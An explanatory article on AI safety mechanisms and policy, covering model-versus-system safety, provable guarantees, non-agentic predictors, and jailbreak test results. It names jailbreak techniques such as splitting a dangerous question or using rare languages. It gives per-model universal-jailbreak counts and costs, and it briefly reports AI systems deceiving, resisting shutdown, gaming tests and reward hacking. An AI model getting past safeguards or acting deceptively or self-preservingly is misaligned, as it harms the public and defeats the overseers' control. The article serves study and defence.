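# Technical safety mechanisms and policy frameworks for AI: what each can do and how to connect them

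## What are technical safety mechanisms and policy frameworks?

A technical safety mechanism is anything that engineers build into or around an artificial intelligence (AI) system to prevent harm. Examples include training methods, filters that screen a chatbot's conversations, monitoring of its users, and functions inside the chips it runs on. A policy framework is the laws, standards, agreements and institutions that set duties for those who build or use AI and check whether they meet them.

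Technical safety mechanisms and policy frameworks for AI both borrow from safety engineering. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) dates that field to around 1950, when space flight and some military projects forced engineers to study how things fail. Worldwide interest in the safety of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, came after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

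People disagree about whether to rely mainly on technical mechanisms or on policy. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called AI safety an engineering problem at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. According to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026), he said that a company should not release a product unless it is confident that the product is safe, and that firms should move as fast as possible but pause if they sense they are losing control. Under this approach, the company that sells the product decides whether it is safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, quotes him as saying that no new laws are needed. According to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is An Engineering Challenge* (2026), he made the weaker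 claim that safety does not *necessarily* require new laws.

Some researchers hold a more demanding version of the engineering view and want AI that is safe by construction, supported by a proof or a calculated probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three parts that such a system needs. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, in as much detail as the intended use requires. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides assurance that the AI meets the specification, as long as the world model is right. For an AI that sets the dose on a syringe pump, the world model would describe how the drug builds up in the blood, the specification would cap the concentration, and the verifier would have to show that no sensor reading could make the AI exceed the cap.

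*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists a related programme, in which researchers distil part of what a model has learned into ordinary code that a computer can verify. What a model has learned could not all be converted this way, just as a physicist can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered but not the image processing she uses to recognise her mother.

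Another route is to build an AI that has no goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a formal safety argument for a model that only estimates how probable things are, given the evidence. The model's training data separate claims from facts. For example, a company's statement that its product is safe enters the data as evidence that the company said so, which leaves open whether the product is safe (*AI Safety*, 2026). A model that gains nothing from one outcome over another should have no incentive to manipulate people.

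The policy side starts from how societies treat any dangerous product. Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate on 2 December 2026 that the health department would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick, yet that Congress lets companies develop and deploy advanced AI without basic safeguards. His speech appears in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, thinks that much of the necessary law already exists. In *Slippery slop*, she points to product liability, negligence and consumer protection, and asks Congress to consider adding mandatory tests and independent supervision.

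The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues for acting early. Liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that somebody can pay for the damage afterwards. Nobody can pay for a catastrophe on the scale that AI developers themselves warn of, so the law has to work beforehand, through licences, independent tests and the power to halt.

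### One request, from training to answer

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to make a certain virus grow better in the laboratory. A vaccine researcher, a student, and a person planning an attack might all ask this in the same words.

Developers can first prevent harm when they choose the training data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that a model trained on virology papers might be better able to assist with potentially harmful biology. Developers can leave such papers out, but they have to decide which ones are harmful, which depends on context, and leaving them out keeps the same knowledge from vaccine researchers as from attackers.

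The next stage is pre-training, which uses the data to adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. The pre-trained model has broad knowledge but will continue a text about viruses much as it would any other. Developers shape its behaviour in a later stage, post-training. People rate sample answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. If they rate a refusal above laboratory instructions for a dangerous virus, the model learns to refuse.

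Developers also attack their own model with jailbreaks and train it to withstand them. Jailbreaks are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. One jailbreak splits the virus question into a dozen harmless-looking ones. Another asks it in a language that is rare in the training data. If the model has learned dangerous knowledge despite the choice of training data, developers can try "unlearning", a form of training that suppresses it.

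Everything so far acts on the model, the trained program itself. The person with the virus question interacts with a system, which is the model together with its filters, tools, users and setting. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers add classifiers to the system, which are smaller AI programs that label requests or answers as harmful or harmless and can block them. One classifier can check the question and another the answer. Blocking the vaccine researcher by mistake is a false positive. Other monitors read the model's internal computations, or its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out before it answers.

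Some chatbots also act as agents that run code, browse the web or place orders. A developer can confine such an agent to a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot affect the outside world, or require a person to approve its decisions.

A classifier that checks one message at a time may miss a plan spread over many. Account monitoring checks a user's conversations together for signs of malicious use, and the developer can close the account. Developers can also limit who may use a capability. Under trusted access, the vaccine researcher proves her identity and purpose and gets answers that the public does not.

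Classifiers and account monitoring work only when requests pass through computers that the developer or a partner company controls. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so a user may run it at home without either safeguard. The effects of data selection and refusal training remain in the weights, but the user can retrain the model to weaken them, possibly without anyone else knowing.

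### Where rules act on the same chain

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. It sorts the targets of governance into data, computing power, models and deployment. These four categories, plus the user and the place of harm, cover the whole path of the virus question.

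| Point in the chain | What engineers can do there | What rules can require, and of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Build in functions that report, prove or limit use | Chip sellers and cloud providers: whom they may supply |
| Training data | Remove dangerous material | Developers: document what they used |
| Training | Teach refusal, resist jailbreaks, suppress knowledge | Developers: test for dangerous abilities and guard the weights against theft |
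| Release | Keep the weights private, or offer trusted access | Developers: obtain a licence, or hold back a model that fails a test |
| The running system | Classifiers, monitors, sandboxes, human approval | Deployers: fit the system to its setting and supervise it |
| Accounts | Look for patterns of harmful use | Users: answer for what they do; developers: report incidents |
| Where harm would land | Order screening, backups, detection of AI-made content | DNA suppliers, hospitals, infrastructure operators, media platforms: prepare for attacks and failures |

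A deployer is whoever uses a model in a product or service, and is often not the company that trained it. For example, a publisher might build a biology tutor for schools on top of a general model. The publisher knows that its users are teenagers, but the developer may not, so some duties fit the publisher better.

Several proposals before the US Congress belong in the early rows. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects support in both parties for export controls on chips and for a requirement that developers protect model weights from theft. He is less sure of support for mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protection and "kill switches". Whistleblower protection has no row of its own because people inside a company may know about a fault at any of these points.

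The measures in the last row require no contact with the AI. An attacker with instructions for growing a virus still needs the virus, and may have to order genetic material from a company. A rule can require that company to screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who its customers are. In the international report, Bengio and colleagues group such measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt to the next. For an attack with a virus, that might mean screening DNA orders, detecting the outbreak early and tracing contacts, drawing on stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics, and then strengthening international biosecurity rules. Against cyberattacks, they list multi-factor authentication and offline backups.

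Some technical tools exist mainly to serve policy frameworks. For example, a government could use a method for verifying a chip's location to check whether a seller has followed an export rule, though the method would not block harmful answers. Reuel and colleagues call this kind of work technical AI governance, and distinguish it from work that aims directly at making AI systems safer. An interface is the point where a mechanism's measurement, record or control supports a legal duty, and it can be designed in many ways.

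### Misuse, malfunction and systemic harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is harm that a person deliberately does with an AI system, such as fraud, blackmail, fake intimate images, cyberattacks or help with weapons. Malfunctions can cause harm even when the user means none, as when a chatbot invents a laboratory step, a technician follows it, and somebody falls ill. They also include loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

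Systemic harm comes from the spread of AI through society and the economy. The international report includes lost jobs and weakened human autonomy in this category. Concentrated power and unequal access are also systemic harms, as when a few companies decide which laboratories may ask AI about viruses. The term can mislead because the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A bioweapon built with a chatbot's help could therefore count as systemic under the Act and as malicious use in the report.

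Different kinds of harm need different mechanisms. Safeguards against misuse are meant to distinguish bad requests or users from good ones. This doesn't help the technician, whose request was good. Nor can a classifier detect concentration of power from individual conversations, since each one may be harmless.

One ability can also contribute to several kinds of harm. McDermid and colleagues use the engineering term "common cause" for a single underlying issue that causes several failures together. They suggest that a model able to speed up AI research might be a common cause, because it could lead to models that act autonomously or help with biological and cyber attacks.

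### What people mean by "safe"

Many claims that an AI is safe rest on the idea that the model behaves as its makers intend. The proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* show that a system meets its specification, relative to a model of the world. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests is a rougher way to pursue the same aim. McDermid and colleagues call this "upstream" safety because it concerns what a model can do before anyone has decided how to use it.

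Traditional safety engineers, by contrast, call a system safe if it does no unacceptable harm in its setting. McDermid and colleagues call this "downstream" safety, and illustrate it with a humanoid robot that needs different controls in different settings. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, it mostly endangers maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they come near.

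Even simple parts are hard to judge without knowing how they will be used. For example, a flat electric motor for cars might be installed at each wheel or as a single motor on the rear axle, and an engineer who wants to analyse the motor by itself has to consider every arrangement. A general-purpose model is harder to judge by itself because it can go into far more products than a motor can.

Regulators in aviation and other fields often rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Making one takes more than knowledge of the machine. According to a blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, expert engineers cannot design a safe car alone, because they also need people who know what different human bodies can tolerate.

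The widest meaning is that society is better protected overall. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that an AI can behave as intended while the society around it becomes less safe. If AI does exactly what its developer says, the result may be an extreme concentration of power. If it obeys whoever is using it, many people could exploit weak points in laws and norms that they aren't clever enough to exploit now, and the result might look something like anarchy. Krueger allows that norms may adapt if the change is smooth enough.

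Much of the dispute between engineers and advocates of regulation comes from mixing these meanings. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question about viruses behaves as its makers intend, but it may do harm in a vaccine laboratory by withholding help. Whether it makes society safer depends on what else an attacker could use and whether DNA suppliers screen their orders. If every supplier in a country screens orders, a chatbot that answers freely might add little danger there.

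The more careful advocates of safe design acknowledge the limits of their claims. Bengio and colleagues say the guarantees for their predictor do not rule out its use inside an agentic system, one that does pursue goals. *AI Safety* therefore treats such a model as one layer, to be combined with checks on the whole system. From the governance side, Reuel and colleagues warn against "techno-solutionism", relying only on technical fixes for social problems that are partly about values. Other critics deny that safety can be a property of a model at all.

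Huang and Sanders, by contrast, talk mostly about products. Both want unsafe products kept off the market, but Huang would leave that judgment to the company and Sanders to public authorities. Khan also proposes breaking up the largest AI companies so that no single firm controls a critical technology along with its inputs and distribution. This proposal addresses concentrated power, a concern that even perfectly behaved models would not resolve.

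## Can a model or an architecture be safe on its own?

Whether a chatbot's answer does harm often depends on what somebody does with it afterwards. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a well-known argument on this fact in an essay of March 2024, *AI safety is not a model property*. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on the context in which somebody uses it.
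2. A person who plans harm can use a model without giving it that context.
3. So the model often lacks the information it would need to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.
4. So a model that has to prevent misuse by itself will help some attackers and turn away some honest users.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must be mainly outside the model. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

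Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models can write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to one person from public information. But the text of such an email may be ordinary, such as a request to open an attached file because a project deadline is close. The harmful part is the file, which the model never receives, and a manager might want the same email for honest reasons. To ensure that a model never writes phishing emails, a developer would therefore have to stop it from writing any emails.

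Narayanan and Kapoor regard jailbreaks as potentially fixable, but this problem is different because the fraudster doesn't have to get around any safeguard. Better refusal training wouldn't help, since the honest and the dishonest request can be the same string of words. Disinformation poses a similar problem. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarise real news for a propagandist, who would add the misleading frame afterwards.

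In their example about biological weapons, they also say that information on pathogens was already on the internet, and that obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work were the harder steps. This describes how much models added in early 2024, and it can go out of date as models improve. The argument from missing context doesn't depend on it, because most of a weapon maker's questions would also come up in ordinary bioengineering, however good the answers are.

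Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. AI-made sexual images of children are wrong however they are used, so a model can refuse to make them regardless of context. Another exception is memorised copyrighted text. They first included sexual images of adults who had not consented, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to check who has consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because honest users lose much less than they would if a model refused to write any emails.

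### When refusing everybody makes sense

The case of nude images shows that a model which cannot tell honest from dishonest requests can still refuse them all, and that this is sometimes the right policy. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the people who send a certain request mean harm, that answering one of them adds harm worth *H*, and that refusing an honest person costs *B*. Refusing everybody prevents more harm than it causes when

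*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

For ordinary emails, *p* and *H* are both small, so refusal makes no sense. For sexual images of children, *B* is zero. For help with making a virus more dangerous, perhaps one person in a million intends harm. If a refusal costs each honest researcher the equivalent of $100, refusing everybody is worthwhile once an answer to the one attacker adds more than about $100 million of expected harm. *H* counts only the harm the answer adds beyond what the attacker could do anyway, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk.

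Missing context therefore gives refusal drawbacks, but refusal can still be useful. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) makes a similar argument in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to the essay. He agrees with a number of the essay's points, but says that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting. Choosing well takes skill, and he thinks blanket statements that rule out either option don't help.

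The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can tell from a model alone whether it is safe, but they say that training models to refuse and testing them with attacks are useful. O'Keefe claims that changing the model can reduce the danger. Both can be true, just as better tyres prevent crashes even though nobody can judge whether a set of tyres is safe without knowing the car, the load and the road.

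The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes the wider dispute over rules for models. Supporters think that some outputs are harmful in themselves and that developers can prevent them most cheaply. Critics answer that such rules hold back useful products and research while preventing little harm. The publication finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling but aims to structure the debate rather than settle it.

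Another option is to limit what a model can do. *Position* (2026) calls for capability control as a goal separate from alignment and proposes hard limits that should hold even when a user tries to get around them. A model that never learned how to do something cannot explain it to anyone, so this protection doesn't depend on identifying the user. But honest users lose the same ability, and the model may be able to piece together the missing knowledge from harmless parts. The paper lists both as open problems. It recommends combining controls on the training data, the model and the running system, because each fails in its own way when used alone.

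Account monitoring can supply some of the missing context. Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse is easier to detect afterwards than to prevent request by request, partly because a disinformation campaign on social media may reveal what an earlier request was for. The company that runs the system has this information, but the model answering a single request doesn't. Checking each model separately also has limits. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe by itself.

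### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

Safety engineers reached a similar conclusion long before chatbots. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, holds that accidents come from interactions among people, organisations and machines, and can happen even when every part works as its makers intended. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her work to AI. Her first lesson, as the paper presents it, is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

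Dobbe (2025) notes in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that near-perfect accuracy makes a facial recognition system more dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to persecute a minority. Dobbe also points out that weather models are often wrong, yet aviation stays safe because crews get fresh measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) concentrates on technical means but includes mass surveillance and the strengthening of authoritarian governments among the harms that those means cannot address alone.

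The evidence from accidents is mixed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024; written in 2020) examines two fatal crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the test driver was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers had a tool for reviewing drivers' behavior but rarely used it. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause.

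In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, because its system did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but did nothing. The National Transportation Safety Board named overreliance on automation among the key causes. Autopilot used the driver's handling of the steering wheel to monitor his attention, and the board found that this did not work well.

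Raji and Dobbe conclude that the main causes lay in how people dealt with the safety features. But a component also failed in both crashes, and a better vision system would probably have saved a life. The findings show that such failures were foreseeable and that the people around the machine were badly placed to catch them, not that improving components is a waste of effort.

Dobbe's 2022 chapter uses Leveson's more precise account of what goes wrong. Anyone or anything that controls a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act on the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it works. Dobbe applies this to a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities, with the help of a system that classified people by risk, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues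 that the system relied on illegitimate data, contained no model of what a false accusation does to a family, and had no safeguard to prevent one.

The same conditions explain the phishing case. The chatbot can act, by writing the email or refusing, but it cannot observe the attachment. An email scanner can observe it, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses as the better defence.

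In his 2025 brief, Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Leveson's definition of safety implies that a model cannot be safe in isolation, but the claim about general-purpose AI also depends on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has few physical limits, so its makers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what it should and should not do. Large language models are an extreme case, and Dobbe suggests that many safety-critical jobs may need a simpler model, or no AI at all. That may be right for a hospital or a power station, but his own example of weather forecasts suggests that a good surrounding system can sometimes make up for a component that nobody fully trusts.

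### Proofs that cover the surroundings

Some engineers would answer these critics by extending a mathematical proof to cover the surroundings as well as the model. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes the most ambitious plan. Neural networks would discover useful knowledge and algorithms, as they do now. AI tools would then rewrite these as proof-carrying code, which is ordinary program code with a proof that it meets a specification. Chips would run only code with a valid proof, and drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories would check that a formal rule was met before acting. A terrorist group trying to make and spread a virus with AI would then face a check at every stage, from the design software to the drone.

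This plan doesn't require anyone to trust the AI that writes the proof. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, and a complete checker for one proof language takes about 300 lines of code. No AI, however intelligent, could get a false theorem past a correct checker. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were writing the code and writing its proof. AI has since become much better at both, so more of the remaining difficulty lies in deciding what to prove.

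They also argue that only a proof can guarantee safety. Kurt Gödel proved that any statement that is true in every situation consistent with a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. So if no proof of a system's safety exists, the system is unsafe in some situation consistent with the assumptions, and a clever adversary may find it. But that situation may never occur in the real world. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find.

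Any such proof depends on its assumptions about the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Hardware is a more practical worry. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machines they ran on. To address this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose building devices that detect tampering and erase their secret keys, and proving properties of those devices too.

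Tegmark and Omohundro write that their plan "can also eliminate misuse", because a malicious user could not talk an AI into something it provably cannot do, or run an altered copy on chips that reject unproved code. But this requires global industry standards and a mandate for every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware, which they compare to the rules that make drug companies prove a medicine's safety before selling it. The plan therefore depends heavily on law, and a supplier who kept selling ordinary chips would leave a way around the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that no amount of technical work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captures its national government.

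### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which both of them co-authored, accepts more kinds of guarantee. Its verifier may supply a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches the exact value as the computer runs longer. The paper recommends these over tests because tests can miss problems. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

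The paper gives a simple way to calculate how much errors in the world model weaken a proved guarantee. If the world model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a property that the verifier has proved will hold in the real world over *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if *ε* is one in a million, but only about 37% if *ε* is one in a thousand.

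People are the hardest part of the world to model. The paper suggests that a world model could list a range of things a person might do, and that the verifier should check the specification against each one. This works well for a syringe pump, because the pump caps the dose no matter what order a nurse presses the buttons in.

Proving safety works badly for a chatbot. If the specification forbids contributing to harm and the proof has to hold for every possible user, a chatbot can pass only by writing no emails, because someone might attach a harmful file to one. Advocates of guarantees agree with critics that harm is hard to specify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* uses a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice as an example, since harm can depend on many facts about the world in complicated ways.

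A narrower specification avoids the difficulty. One example in the paper is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification can ignore the customer's intentions because the forbidden product is dangerous whoever orders it. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes a similarly modest "Engineer AI", which would supply devices along with proofs that non-AI software could check. The result would be a program that somebody could certify as safe for certain uses.

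*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. Second, an AI that could plan well enough to threaten humanity would have to predict the world accurately, so accurate world models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and a world model makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. The second reply helps with loss of control but not with phishing, which involves no large-scale planning and where the missing fact is one person's intention. The paper treats politics as a separate problem and says that technical solutions will not be enough unless people implement them globally.

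### An AI without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to agency, the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals. An agent with almost any goal may reach it more easily if it stays switched on and gains resources. The paper proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could help human scientists, support research on more capable AI, or act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, for instance, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the system would block the patch if the risk was too high.

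Even a pure predictor can influence what it predicts, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. Scientist AI is therefore designed to make its forecasts for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that neural networks are hard to prove safe, because they are complicated statistical models of often chaotic processes such as human behaviour. Most designs that aim for principled guarantees therefore avoid neural networks or change the standard way of training them. Scientist AI keeps the networks but drops any training that rewards them for the effects of their answers.

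In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues turn the idea into a mathematical bound. They consider harms that a predictor could cause only through many wrong answers that fit together, each understating the danger at the right moment. Very few of all possible predictors would have such a pattern of errors, and nothing in the training rewards it. For a given harm and safety threshold, and under the paper's assumptions,

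probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose we group all possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and *C* is a limit on the factor by which training can increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

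The bound is useful only if these two numbers are small, and the argument that they are small rests on plausibility rather than measurement. The paper defines danger by the best estimate that the data support, which can differ from the truth. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is poisonous, an honest predictor may rate it as harmless. The data must also come from a process that nobody has designed to mislead the predictor. Finally, the whole design needs a program that separates claims from facts in the raw text. The paper gives requirements for this program but no finished algorithm.

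The 2026 paper plainly excludes misuse from its guarantee, along with honest mistakes, questions designed to trick the predictor, agents built on top of it, and groups of interacting predictors. An honest predictor may even help an attacker, since a correct answer about growing a virus is more useful than a muddled one. The guardrail could block that answer, but only if the system's operators have kept the guardrail and set a strict threshold. The 2025 paper describes people who might release a dangerous AI on purpose, for profit or malice, or because they want superintelligent machines to replace humanity.

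### When the danger comes from the model

The argument about missing context depends on the deciding facts lying outside the model, as they do in phishing, where they are in the fraudster's attachment. For loss of control, many of these facts are inside the model, such as what its training has disposed it to do and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues cite mounting evidence of deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in AI systems, including systems that recognise an evaluation and adjust to it. More information about the user would not correct such a disposition, though different training might.

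Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this. Although its title is broader, their essay is primarily about misuse, and they say its argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its makers wanted.

The system-safety argument covers more of loss of control, because it concerns accidents in general. How much harm a model that tends to resist being switched off can do depends on whether it can reach the internet, spend money or copy itself, and on whether its operators notice and have the authority to stop it. Uber's managers rarely used their monitoring tool, and operators could neglect an emergency switch in the same way.

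But an AI agent with goals of its own is a special case, because it might look for gaps in its supervision, whereas a weather model doesn't look for gaps in a pilot's training. Tegmark and Omohundro, who also draw on Leveson, therefore want designs that hold against an intelligent opponent. Work on the model has an advantage here that it lacks against phishing, because removing a tendency to deceive removes it from every product that uses the model. The benefit lasts only while people keep to the design, since somebody could wrap an honest predictor in code that pursues goals and leave out the guardrail.

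Narayanan and Kapoor's argument proves that if honest and dishonest people send the same request and differ only in what they do next, no training method, filter or proof that works from the request alone can serve the honest people and stop the others. This is true of every architecture, including one that cannot develop goals. The argument doesn't prove that refusals are useless, or that loss of control has no remedy inside the model.

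Defences outside the model are not necessarily good enough either. Email scanners have had a couple of decades to improve, and other kinds of misuse have no equivalent defence. Narayanan and Kapoor note that everybody has to change how they judge whether a picture is real, because any image might now come from an AI. They think that developers have a moral duty to bear some of this burden, since they profit from the good uses, but that the law has no tool to make them.

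## How much protection do technical safeguards give today?

The protection technical safeguards give depends heavily on the model. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks against four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with weapons or cyberattacks from each. The estimate was under $300 for two of the models, and the testers found no reliable way past the safeguards of the other two.

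For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. They then built 1,500 attacks from 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources. A program made 1,000 of the attacks by combining blocks at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500. The team called an attack a universal jailbreak if it got harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in a field. Such an attack is more dangerous than a single lucky success because the attacker can reuse it for other questions.

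| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

An attacker refused by one model can try another, so one company's strong safeguards do little against people who know of a weaker model. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 cost only $24 to find. The paper also reports that every weakness the testers found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the two models that withstood the testing, had spent more than a year improving their defences. Most of the gap therefore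 seems to come from how much companies invest in safeguards, which a rule could change.

### What the zeros mean

None of the 1,000 random attacks was a universal jailbreak, but if they were a fair sample, up to about three in every thousand possible combinations could still work, at 95% confidence. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so that could mean 300,000 working attacks. The $14,000 figure is a minimum, and an organised group could afford it.

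The test also has a high bar for success. An automated grader classified each answer as harmful or not, and the team compared 600 of its classifications with people's judgments. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. The counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and a model with no universal jailbreaks may still have given some harmful answers.

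The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, although the newer model did no better in the other four fields. The biology result suggests progress against the most feared kind of misuse, but it is uncertain because the grader missed about a third of the successful biology attacks, a larger share than in any other field.

Neither the grader nor the people checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so the test doesn't show how much an attacker would have gained. Timm and colleagues also left out the often stronger attacks that adapt to a particular model's replies.

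### Experts still get through

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced systems, can spend hours on one system. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The forbidden information they extracted with these jailbreaks was almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given.

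Breaking through safeguards has become much harder, however. The institute compared two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the earlier one, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would take far longer. Biology is among the best-defended fields, and the experts usually broke through the same model's safeguards much faster in other fields. Some harmful requests needed no jailbreak.

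This is consistent with the zeros in FAR.AI's table, because a model can resist 1,500 fixed attacks and still be jailbroken by a patient expert who learns from each failure. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers may have strengthened their defences since, but no published test shows that any system withstands a determined and skilled attacker.

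Safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable. Using data from a public attack competition, the institute found that models' scores on a standard ability test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

Safeguards also protect less well against attackers who can try repeatedly. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. Developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025 showed that skilled attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each one would succeed only about 7% of the time. A company could therefore truthfully report that it stops 93% of attempts, even though about half of skilled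 attackers succeed within ten tries.

### Why most blocks hit harmless requests

The tests so far measure how many harmful requests get through. A safeguard can also fail by blocking harmless requests, which happens far more often when harmful requests are rare.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 1%. The classifier blocks 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one in a thousand blocked requests is harmful.

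In general,

share of blocks that are justified = (*p* × *c*) / (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate. When *p* is tiny, *f* matters much more than *c*. If the classifier in the example caught every harmful request, it would stop one more. If its false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, it would spare 90,000 harmless requests. For half of the blocks to be justified, the rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

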